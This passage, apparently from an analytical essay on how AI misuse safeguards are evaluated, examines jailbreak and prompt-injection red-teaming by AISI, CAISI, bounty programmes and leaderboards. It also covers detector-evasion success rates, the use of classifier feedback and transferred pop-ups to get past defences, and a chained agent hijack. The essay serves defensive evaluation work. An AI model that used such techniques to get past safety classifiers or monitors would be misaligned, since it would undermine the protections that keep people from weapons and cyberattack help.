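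The comparison lacks an uninformed attacker who was trying to evade a safeguard. A real attacker whose prompts keep getting blocked will change them, even without knowing why they fail, but the ordinary attack never did. Comparing it with the informed attack is like comparing MELON's 23% and 95% while leaving out the 76%. The falls in the table therefore probably overstate how much of the damage came from knowing the mechanism.

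They are also falls in detection, which is only half of what an attacker needs. A prompt that slips past the detector is useless if the model then refuses to answer. To combine the two, Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of attacks that jailbreak the model by the share that escape detection:

**evasion success = jailbreak rate × (1 − detection rate)**

For the informed attack on HiddenDetect, this gives 0.81 × 0.96, or 78%. For the other three older detectors, the result is between 48% and 62% on Llama 2. The formula is exact only if the detector catches working jailbreaks as often as failed ones. If it catches working ones more often, the true figures are lower.

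MTK did far better: attacks evaded it 17% of the time on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna. It tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours among a set of reference prompts change from one layer of the model to the next. If this result holds up, MTK stays fairly strong even against people who know exactly how it works.

One reason for caution, though, is that the people who designed MTK also designed the attacks on it. Another is that all three attacks used substitute goals that only approximate what MTK measures, because an attacker can't compute a gradient through its ranking step. A defence can resist such attacks because it is robust or only because the substitutes are poor, which is the possibility that gives *Obfuscated Gradients* its title. Attacks based on search or reinforcement learning don't need a gradient through the ranking step, so they would be an obvious next test.

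### Whether attackers need to be told

The MELON result suggests that attackers can do a lot without being told how a defence works. In another example, the search attack beat Google's Model Armor 90% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Model Armor is the only proprietary filter of the four in the study. Some of the researchers work for Google DeepMind, but the attack they describe used feedback from the filter, including its confidence score. Hiding that score would make the same attack harder.

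Attackers can succeed knowing only whether a safeguard flagged each request. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in February 2026 that an automated attack using only this information had succeeded against leading commercial classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) add in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the attack took months to develop, needed hundreds of thousands of queries and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

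This result shows that keeping a classifier's details secret doesn't protect it from a skilled attacker who can query it almost without limit. It is weaker evidence about attackers using ordinary accounts, which would probably be banned long before the attack finished. It also doesn't show how much knowing the mechanism helps, because nobody ran the same attack with the classifier's weights. Suppose an informed attacker needed 2,000 queries and an uninformed one needed 600,000. Both would succeed if allowed a million queries, but only the informed attacker would succeed if allowed 10,000, so secrecy would seem to make no difference in the first test and look decisive in the second. For classifiers like these, the number of queries that knowledge saves may be a more useful measure than the difference in success rates at any one query limit.

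People also seem able to break defences without much information. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, participants collectively broke every scenario, even though the organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell them that a defence might be present. The search attack was also run on 29 of these scenarios. It succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual who attempted all 29 reached 75%.

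A defence counted as broken if any contestant succeeded once, but most submissions failed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded when there was no defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.4% chance of success, a contestant would need about 173 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. MELON therefore seems to have slowed contestants considerably on this model, though it didn't stop them.

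Those submission rates are hard to interpret, however. For five of the six models, success was higher with PromptGuard on than off. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers, so the difference probably reflects who entered which challenge and how hard they tried. No group of contestants knew about the defences, so the contest also can't show how much faster informed people would have been. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in the system.

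Attackers can also develop an attack on one model and use it against another. In the web-agent benchmark, Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups that had worked on one model and tried them, unchanged, on two others with the same defences. Average success ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%, compared with 96.6% and 98.3% on the original model. Because the attacker made no queries to the new targets, bans and query limits would not have affected this attacker, as with the altered images that Fenaux and colleagues studied.

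The averages slightly overstate how well the pop-ups transfer, because they cover only pop-ups that had already worked once and include defences that hardly ever raised an alarm. The attacker also needed access to the same defence while preparing the pop-ups. That access is easy to get when a company uses a published detector, and many of the detectors in the benchmark are published. It is much harder to get when the only copy of a classifier is on the company's own servers, where the company can see each practice query.

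## What a break found with privileged access shows

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown government testers parts of their safeguards that customers never see. The testers come from AISI in Britain and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which work with the companies under voluntary agreements. When the testers break a safeguard, the company can answer that ordinary attackers wouldn't have had the same help. This answer is much stronger if an attacker would need that help to use the attack, not just to find it.

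### What the testers received

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The tests covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let AISI read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, the reasoning these models write out before they decide whether to flag something. The company switched off some mitigations so AISI could test the others separately.

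Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. The institutes also had models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, documents about the safeguards' architecture and known flaws, and live classifier scores, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI confirms in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

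| Access | Company | How it speeds the search |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and early versions | Both | Testers can start before launch, while the design is still easy to change |
| Models with safeguards removed | Both | Testers can see what a full harmful answer looks like, and add the defences back gradually |
| Internal policy on what to block | Both | Testers learn where the line is without probing for it |
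| Details of the design | Both | Testers can go straight to the likely weak points |
| The monitor's chain of thought | OpenAI | Testers learn why the monitor flagged an attempt |
| Live classifier scores | Anthropic | Testers can tell whether a blocked attempt came closer than the last one |
| Account bans switched off | OpenAI | Testers can fail repeatedly without losing their accounts |

Testing layers separately can save a lot of work. Suppose a safeguard has three layers, and a tester has 20 ideas for beating each one, only one of which works. A tester who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded may have to try 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, while one who can test each layer alone needs at most 60 attempts. The real saving is probably smaller, because one trick may beat several layers, and ordinary users can sometimes tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked them.

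The 2025 tests led to more than a dozen detailed reports to OpenAI. Some concerned configuration mistakes that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. At Anthropic, testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so the classifiers missed them, and the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided, including ones in which the model acts as an agent over many turns, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also notes. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration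 problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The jailbreak therefore shows only that the version AISI tested was weak.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, after several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and the company tried to fix them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes AISI's access as "extensive grey box access". The testers could read the safety monitor's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy, and saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. They found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and seemed to leave its hacking ability intact.

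OpenAI most wants to prevent universal jailbreaks that last through a long task. It worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one task because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would soon give up or run out of money.

The repeated breaks are more informative than a single one would be. AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks after OpenAI's fixes, and it expected further testing to find similar ones. If the fixes after one round had removed the underlying weakness, AISI should have found the next round much harder. AISI also learned about the system as it went, so the safeguards may have improved between rounds, but not enough to stop an increasingly experienced team.

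OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The company tested the best attack from the search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI added mitigations, though the 0% applies only to that attack. AISI's results suggest that a few hours of expert work with good access can find weaknesses that a very large automated search misses.

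Four private testing organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, with access that included the monitor's chain of thought and live classifier labels. Before launch, OpenAI mitigated everything they found. It describes its response to AISI's jailbreaks a little more cautiously, saying that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" them.

### Newer models

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations again had grey-box access, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to elicit forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with developing exploits, and the company then added mitigations.

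The internal searches had access to Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's safeguard policies, which the company says made breaks easier to find than working from the model's responses alone. That access could help explain why the two groups' results differed. But the groups also used different methods and amounts of computing power, and perhaps different definitions of success, so the comparison can't show how much the access contributed.

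AISI has published other results on Astra, but they don't measure its safeguards against misuse. In September it found that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) notes that the model's cyber classifiers were off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI also disabled the safeguards in a later test, in which Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened practice network. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded to the later result by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

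OpenAI's response is correct for a test run with the classifiers off, because such a test can't show how well they work. But in the GPT-5.6 tests, the safeguards were running and AISI was trying to beat them.

AISI's list of red-team posts includes no safeguard test of Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because the list also omits the GPT-5.6 safeguard test, whose results appeared in OpenAI's system card.

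### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI made its argument most fully in 2025. It listed the monitors' chain of thought, details of the safeguards' design and the disabled bans, and wrote: "These are resources and conditions that real-world attackers would not have access to." It added that some of the failures AISI found would be "much more difficult" for malicious users to encounter without this access and AISI's expertise. The GPT-5.6 system card again says that the live feedback "would not be accessible to real-world attackers".

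These statements are about how hard the attacks are to find. OpenAI doesn't claim in them that a finished jailbreak would fail if someone else used it, although a reader could easily get that impression.

Good evidence supports the narrower claim. By the end of the 2025 work, AISI thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack on it took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker who set off that many would probably lose their account before finishing.

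The opposing view is that the flaw exists no matter who finds it. AISI didn't create the weakness by reading a monitor's reasoning, and another attacker might find it by luck, persistence or a better method. OpenAI accepts part of this. It calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models", thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to discover. AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

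AISI's and OpenAI's claims are largely compatible. AISI's jailbreaks show that GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, as they stood in each round, were not robust against a skilled team with grey-box access and a few hours, and therefore not against a fully informed team with the same amount of time. Of the invented filters, they could have resembled Curtain or Paper, but not Granite. OpenAI in effect replied that they were closer to Curtain. If so, much of their protection came from what attackers couldn't see and from the risk of a ban, and a leaked policy document or a former tester could make the next jailbreak much easier to find.

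### Finding an attack and using it

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why the two kinds of access should be treated separately. CAISI had early access to the product, which helped it understand the system's architecture, and later attacked the released version. It found two security vulnerabilities but first thought other protections made them useless. It then combined them with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the chain worked about 50% of the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

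The early access may well have made this attack easier to find, but using the attack didn't require that access, because CAISI demonstrated it on the system that OpenAI had released. Someone who obtained the finished attack before the fix would have needed the skill to run it, but not CAISI's history with the product.

A jailbreak can also contain the inside information used to design it. Suppose a tester reads the internal policy, notices an exception for a certain kind of request, and designs a jailbreak around it. People who copy the jailbreak can exploit the exception without seeing the policy. OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on many prohibited requests without a new design for each, so people who use one shouldn't need to repeat the search that produced it.

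Privileged access can still matter when someone uses an attack, for at least three reasons:

- **A missing layer.** The testers may have developed the attack with a mitigation switched off, and that mitigation might stop it in the public product.
- **Feedback during the attack.** The testers may have used the classifier's labels to adjust each new request. An ordinary user would see only that some requests had failed, and might not know how to adjust them.
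- **Bans.** An attack may get past the filters often enough to work in a test but still set off so many alarms that a real user loses the account.

Bans matter most in long tasks. Suppose a jailbreak has a 2% chance of triggering a ban on each turn, independently of the others. A user would finish a 10-turn task 82% of the time (0.98^10), but a 100-turn task only 13% of the time (0.98^100). If the risk were 0.1% per turn, the user would finish the 100-turn task 90% of the time. Testers would have to leave enforcement on to learn whether a jailbreak that looks dangerous in a short demonstration would be nearly useless for a long cyberattack or would work almost every time.

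### What would settle the dispute

The quickest check is to replay the finished attack through an ordinary account, with every filter, monitor and ban rule active. The replay has to happen before the developer fixes the jailbreak, or on a saved copy of the old version with the same settings as the public product. A replay after the fix shows only whether the fix stops that attack.

Replaying an attack that was found with privileged access can't show how hard it would be to find without that access. A new team with equal skill has to search the same version without the access to test that. The original testers can't do it because they can't forget what they learned. The new team might find a different jailbreak, which would be just as informative.

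| Finished attack, ordinary account | New search without privileged access | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Succeeds about as quickly | The access made little difference, and the safeguard is weak against ordinary attackers too |
| Works | Takes much longer | Secrecy delays discovery, but anyone who obtains the attack can use it |
| Fails | Succeeds about as quickly with another attack | The original attack depended on the test conditions, but the safeguard is still weak |
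| Fails | Takes much longer, or finds nothing | OpenAI's reply is largely right for attackers with this skill and budget |

The second row seems the most likely for universal jailbreaks, because privileged access mainly helps with finding them. In that case, OpenAI could truthfully say that few people would have found the jailbreak, but its critics would still be right that one finder is enough.

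The difference in time is the most useful number from such a test, but a large difference is less reassuring when many people are looking. Suppose a search takes an average of 5 hours with privileged access and 50 without it, and that every hour of work has the same chance of success. The chance that a group without the access finds a jailbreak in *H* total hours is

**1 − e^(−H/50)**

One attacker working for 10 hours has about an 18% chance of succeeding. With twenty attackers each working for 10 hours, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. This assumes that they don't try the same ideas and that nobody gets banned, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, a tenfold delay for one attacker might not protect a popular product for long.

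AISI already measures jailbreaking effort in ways that could show how much privileged access helps. For certain kinds of malicious request, it found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. These results compare different models or topics, and a comparison of the same model and topic with and without privileged access is still missing.

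For GPT-5.6, the closest thing to an uninformed search is FAR.AI's leaderboard test, which recombined publicly documented jailbreaks and found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI succeeded within hours, but its privileged access may not explain the difference. AISI's experts could invent new attacks, each group set its own standard for a universal jailbreak, and AISI attacked pre-launch versions that OpenAI then changed.

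OpenAI's description of AISI's GPT-5.6 tests includes neither a replay of the jailbreaks through an ordinary account nor a second search without the extra access. The replay should take little extra work, because OpenAI already reproduces reported jailbreaks to fix them. It could run each jailbreak through an ordinary account before fixing it and publish how often it worked.

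## What it shows when testers fail to break a safeguard

A null result is a test in which the attackers fail to break the safeguard. Any measured success rate is only a lower bound on A, the highest success rate an attacker could achieve, so a null result alone shows only that A is at least zero, which is true of any safeguard. It is evidence of strength only if those attackers would probably have found a weakness had there been one. Research on image classifiers showed that this condition can fail even when the attackers know everything about the defence.

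### Weaknesses that full knowledge did not reveal

An attacker with full access to an image classifier usually relies on the gradient. They use it to change each pixel slightly in the direction that moves the classifier towards a mistake, then recompute it and repeat, perhaps thousands of times, keeping the total change too small for a person to notice.

A defence can make this method fail without removing any of the mistakes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. One of their examples, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Every value between 0.6 and 0.7 gives the same row, so a small change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged. An attacker following the gradient is like someone on a staircase who feels for a slope and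 finds the step level, even though the stairs lead down.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the encoding as designed but replaced its step function with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. The developers' own attack had reduced the accuracy of a model with this encoding to 50%. The new attack reduced it to 0% under the same limit on pixel changes.

Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice was misleading for the next. It was still 32.8% accurate under its developers' strongest attack, and they dismissed a more thorough attack as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over many random choices reduced the accuracy to zero.

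The study covered nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference. All were said to resist attackers with full access, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partly. The other two trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the more modest claims made for them held up.

The developers of the broken defences had tested their own designs, so they knew how the defences worked, but the method they used couldn't make use of that knowledge. Measuring A(full, B) therefore requires testers who know how a safeguard works and use attacks suited to that knowledge.

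### Which warning signs apply to language models

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five signs that an attack is failing because the attack itself is flawed. Most of them compare two attackers, one of whom can do everything the other can. If the more capable attacker does worse, that attacker's method is flawed. The developers' own results for thermometer encoding showed such a sign. On the version trained against attacks, their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while a black-box attack transferred from another model reduced it to 67%.

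Not all of these signs apply to language models. In their 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain that optimising text can be nearly as inefficient as random search, and that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. Researchers also usually limit how much an attacker may change an image, but there is no agreed limit for prompts.

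The last column of the table adapts each warning sign with these differences in mind.

| Warning sign for an image classifier | Use with a language model |
|---|---|
| A single step along the gradient beats many steps | Still useful. If a fixed list of jailbreaks beats an adaptive search that started from the same list, the search is faulty |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Much weaker. People without the weights often beat gradient methods, even when the safeguard hides nothing |
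| An attack with no limit on changes to the image succeeds less than 100% of the time | No direct equivalent. The nearest check is to turn the safeguard off and see whether the attack then works |
| Random sampling finds mistakes that the gradient attack misses | Still useful. Random combinations of known tricks shouldn't beat an expert's choices |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate | Useful if the tester varies the budget instead. More queries or hours should produce more successes |

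If a black-box attack outperforms a white-box one, the white-box attack wasn't the best available. So a developer who reports that gradient attacks failed against a chatbot has shown very little about how robust its safeguards are. The budget check can also mislead, because a success rate that stays at zero may only mean that the test stopped too soon. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, the attacker failed at first and then improved very quickly.

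It is also harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded against a language model than against an image classifier. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but deciding whether a page of chemistry is harmful takes judgement, and researchers often use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that a strong attack may fool the judge as well as the safeguard, and so be counted as a failure. In the extreme case, a developer uses the same judge as an output filter, which removes everything the judge would have counted as harmful and so guarantees the safeguard a perfect score.

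### 4,720 hours by people who knew the architecture

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports a null result and describes the attackers in fair detail. Anthropic had built a prototype with an input classifier and an output classifier, both trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. It invited 405 people through HackerOne to attack the prototype. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

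Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), or roughly 26 hours per active participant. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on what participants reported.

Each participant looked for one jailbreak that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 and paid out $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes. None of the 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions, and nine showed it answering more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report had more than five answers that qualified.

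Anthropic described the system's architecture to participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. An ordinary attacker wouldn't get that feedback, but participants were still well short of full knowledge of the system, which would include the classifiers' weights, training data and thresholds. The published paper also leaves out some details of the method "to preserve system security".

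Four facts limit what this null result shows:

- **The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.** A filter that blocked everything would pass any test of this kind. A later version for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, but the human attackers hadn't targeted it.
- **One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak.** An implementation error had let up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) through after the output classifier raised an alarm. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the deployment and not the classifiers, which is fair if the question is how good the classifiers are. An attacker would have been happy to use it.
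- **Many of the attacks were poor even without a safeguard.** Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, and only about 16% produced a sufficiently detailed answer. They think participants had changed the questions too much while trying to get past the classifiers. The safeguard deserves some credit for that, but the hours included many attempts that could hardly have succeeded.
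- **The standard for success was high.** A jailbreak that answered nine of the ten questions would have counted as a failure, although it might be nearly as useful to an attacker.

Later, AISI's automated attack got past Anthropic's commercial classifiers with hundreds of thousands of queries. This is compatible with the earlier null result, because those testers worked by hand for 26 hours each and could try far fewer queries.

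### No universal jailbreak, then a narrow bypass

The pre-launch tests of Claude Fable 5 are harder to interpret. The testers, who included AISI, spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its statement how they divided the hours or what each group knew about the classifiers.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that AISI had jailbroken every system it had tested, though some took about 7 hours. If AISI had similar time and access with Fable 5, its failure to find a universal jailbreak is much better evidence that the safeguards are strong than the same failure by newcomers would be.

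Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got access back the next day.

The Amazon researchers' report triggered the controls. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government gave little public explanation of its concern. According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security without details, and the company understood that officials believed someone had found a way to bypass the safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when the controls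 ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Officials may have thought that, given Fable 5's hacking ability, any bypass was too dangerous until someone had checked how far it went.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because it gave attackers nothing new. It found that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concludes that the technique unlocked only probably harmless work, which the safeguards block as a safety margin. It also thinks that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers, since every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

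This is a good argument about the answers in Amazon's report, but a weaker one about the technique. The researchers' results with Fable 5 are a lower bound on what the technique could produce. If the technique also worked on harder code, it might reveal vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, and a comparison limited to the reported vulnerabilities wouldn't show this. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement is useful support because CAISI belongs to the same department as Lutnick, but Anthropic is the source for it.

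The bypass was narrow, so it is consistent with the testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic itself expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But even one narrow bypass disproves the claim that nobody can get past the safeguards, which is how people can easily misread "thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak".

### The same attacks on strong and weak models

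A null result is more convincing if the same attacks work on something else, as they do on FAR.AI's leaderboard. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built their attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine in over 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
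|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The attacks worked on Grok and Gemini, so the zeros for the other two models must be due to something about those models or their safeguards. The expert also did far better than random search, so the results pass one of the adapted checks from 2018. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of only $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone.

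The attackers had no inside knowledge of the safeguards and didn't change their attacks when a model refused. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods, which adjust to the target, because they cost too much to run across so many attacks. They note that fixed attacks tend to stop improving against the most robust targets, where adaptive methods can be especially effective. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The test also used only direct chat requests, so it doesn't show how the safeguards perform when a model works as an agent on a long cyberattack.

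FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, asks developers to stop known or easily discovered versions of these jailbreaks from reliably getting help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Under the standard, a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, because other companies already use defences that stop such attacks, but a model that passes may still be insecure. This distinction is right because one working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, and testers can miss a weakness even after 1,500 attempts.

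The automated judge could also have missed some successes. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels on 600 responses, it missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

This calculation probably overstates the problem. The judge missed 33% of successes in biology, so if it missed them evenly, no biology jailbreak could score much above 67%. Yet the expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. The misses are probably concentrated among borderline answers, so a jailbreak that produces clear, detailed answers would still count. Even so, the zeros mean only that no attack had a measured rate above 75%, and some attacks could still have been fairly effective.

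At least one of the two models that passed has a serious weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an apparently universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### What the arithmetic permits

Suppose each attack drawn from some collection has the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a null result:

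**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

If testers fail 300 times and never succeed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with measured rates of 1.8% for Gemini and 6.3% for Grok. The difference between the models is real, but if each of 100 million combinations had an equal chance of selection, a rate of 0.3% would still allow as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks on a model that had just passed the test. The $14,200 figure is also a statistical bound, an estimate of the least that random search would cost to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

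The formula also assumes independent trials. If a tester writes ten jailbreaks and rewords each one 30 times, all 30 versions may fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the 300 attempts count as only ten independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%.

A more serious limit is that the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those tested. An adaptive attacker keeps what almost worked, drops what didn't, and may end up with an attack that random selection from the tester's collection would almost never produce. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, Nasr and colleagues' static attack never succeeded, but their search attack succeeded 75% of the time. If the static attack had failed in 300 independent trials, the tester could have correctly calculated an upper bound of 1% on its success rate, but that bound wouldn't have applied to the search attack.

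Running more random trials doesn't solve this problem. To draw conclusions about adaptive attackers, a tester has to count each attacker's whole attempt as one trial, and there are usually very few such trials. For example, four private organisations failed to find a qualifying jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra. If they are a random sample of similar organisations with similar access, the upper bound on the next one's chance of success is 53%.

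The Constitutional Classifiers test had many more attackers. If its 183 active participants are a random sample of such people, the upper bound on the chance that one more person would find a universal jailbreak in a similar amount of time is about 1.6%. At that rate, another 183 people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same 95% applies after any null result, because the bound is the rate at which a test of that size would succeed 95% of the time. A less pessimistic calculation, which initially treats every possible value of *p* as equally likely, gives a second group of the same size about a 50% chance. Neither figure is very reassuring for a company that expects its product to attract more attackers than the test did.

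### How to state a null result

*Obfuscated Gradients* asks developers to make specific claims that others can test. Its example for an image classifier is 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access who can change each pixel by at most 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Safeguards for language models have no such measure of distance, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether they are effective. But a developer can still report what happened in a form that others can check:

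**These attackers, knowing this and with this budget, found no break of this kind in this version.**

The table fills in the form for the three null results.

| | Constitutional Classifiers prototype | Fable 5 before launch | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | About 183 active participants in a bounty programme | US government, AISI, private organisations, internal teams | An automated toolkit and one red-teamer |
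| Knowledge | The architecture, and which answers had passed | Not stated | Public techniques, nothing special about the safeguards |
| Budget | About 4,720 hours | Thousands of hours | 1,500 fixed attacks on each model |
| Break they looked for | Answers to all ten questions, with half the detail of an unguarded model | A universal jailbreak | Success on over 75% of requests in a domain |
| Known exceptions | An implementation error that let text through | A narrow bypass, reported after launch | A jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol found by other means |

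The version matters because developers keep changing their safeguards. Rando and colleagues observe that companies often patch hosted models after somebody reports an attack, and may not announce it. Fable 5 got a new cyber classifier within three weeks of launch, so the thousands of hours of testing before launch covered a system that customers no longer use. The patched version may well be stronger, but testers need to attack it again to find out. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend ending an evaluation with an adaptive attack designed after the last change to the defence.

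The table's most important gap is what Fable 5's testers knew. If they had the classifiers' weights and training data, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak would suggest a filter like Granite, which holds up against informed attackers. If they had only what customers see, the same result would be just as consistent with a filter like Curtain, which fails once attackers learn its design. Anthropic could settle how much access the testers had by publishing a list of what it gave each group.

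## Whether dangerous knowledge is removed from a model or only hidden in it

Anthropic keeps Fable 5's weights private, so it can choose how much its testers see. An open-weight model runs on its users' own machines, so access controls and input and output filters can't protect it, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out. Its only remaining safeguards are inside the weights, which attackers can inspect and retrain. K is therefore close to full for everyone from the first day, and a safeguard that depended on secrecy about the model would fail almost immediately.

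A model can contain knowledge that ordinary questions don't bring out. If a model is trained on text about a dangerous pathogen and then trained to refuse questions about it, the answers are still in its weights. A model that was never trained on such text is equally unhelpful, but an attacker would have to teach it the answers.

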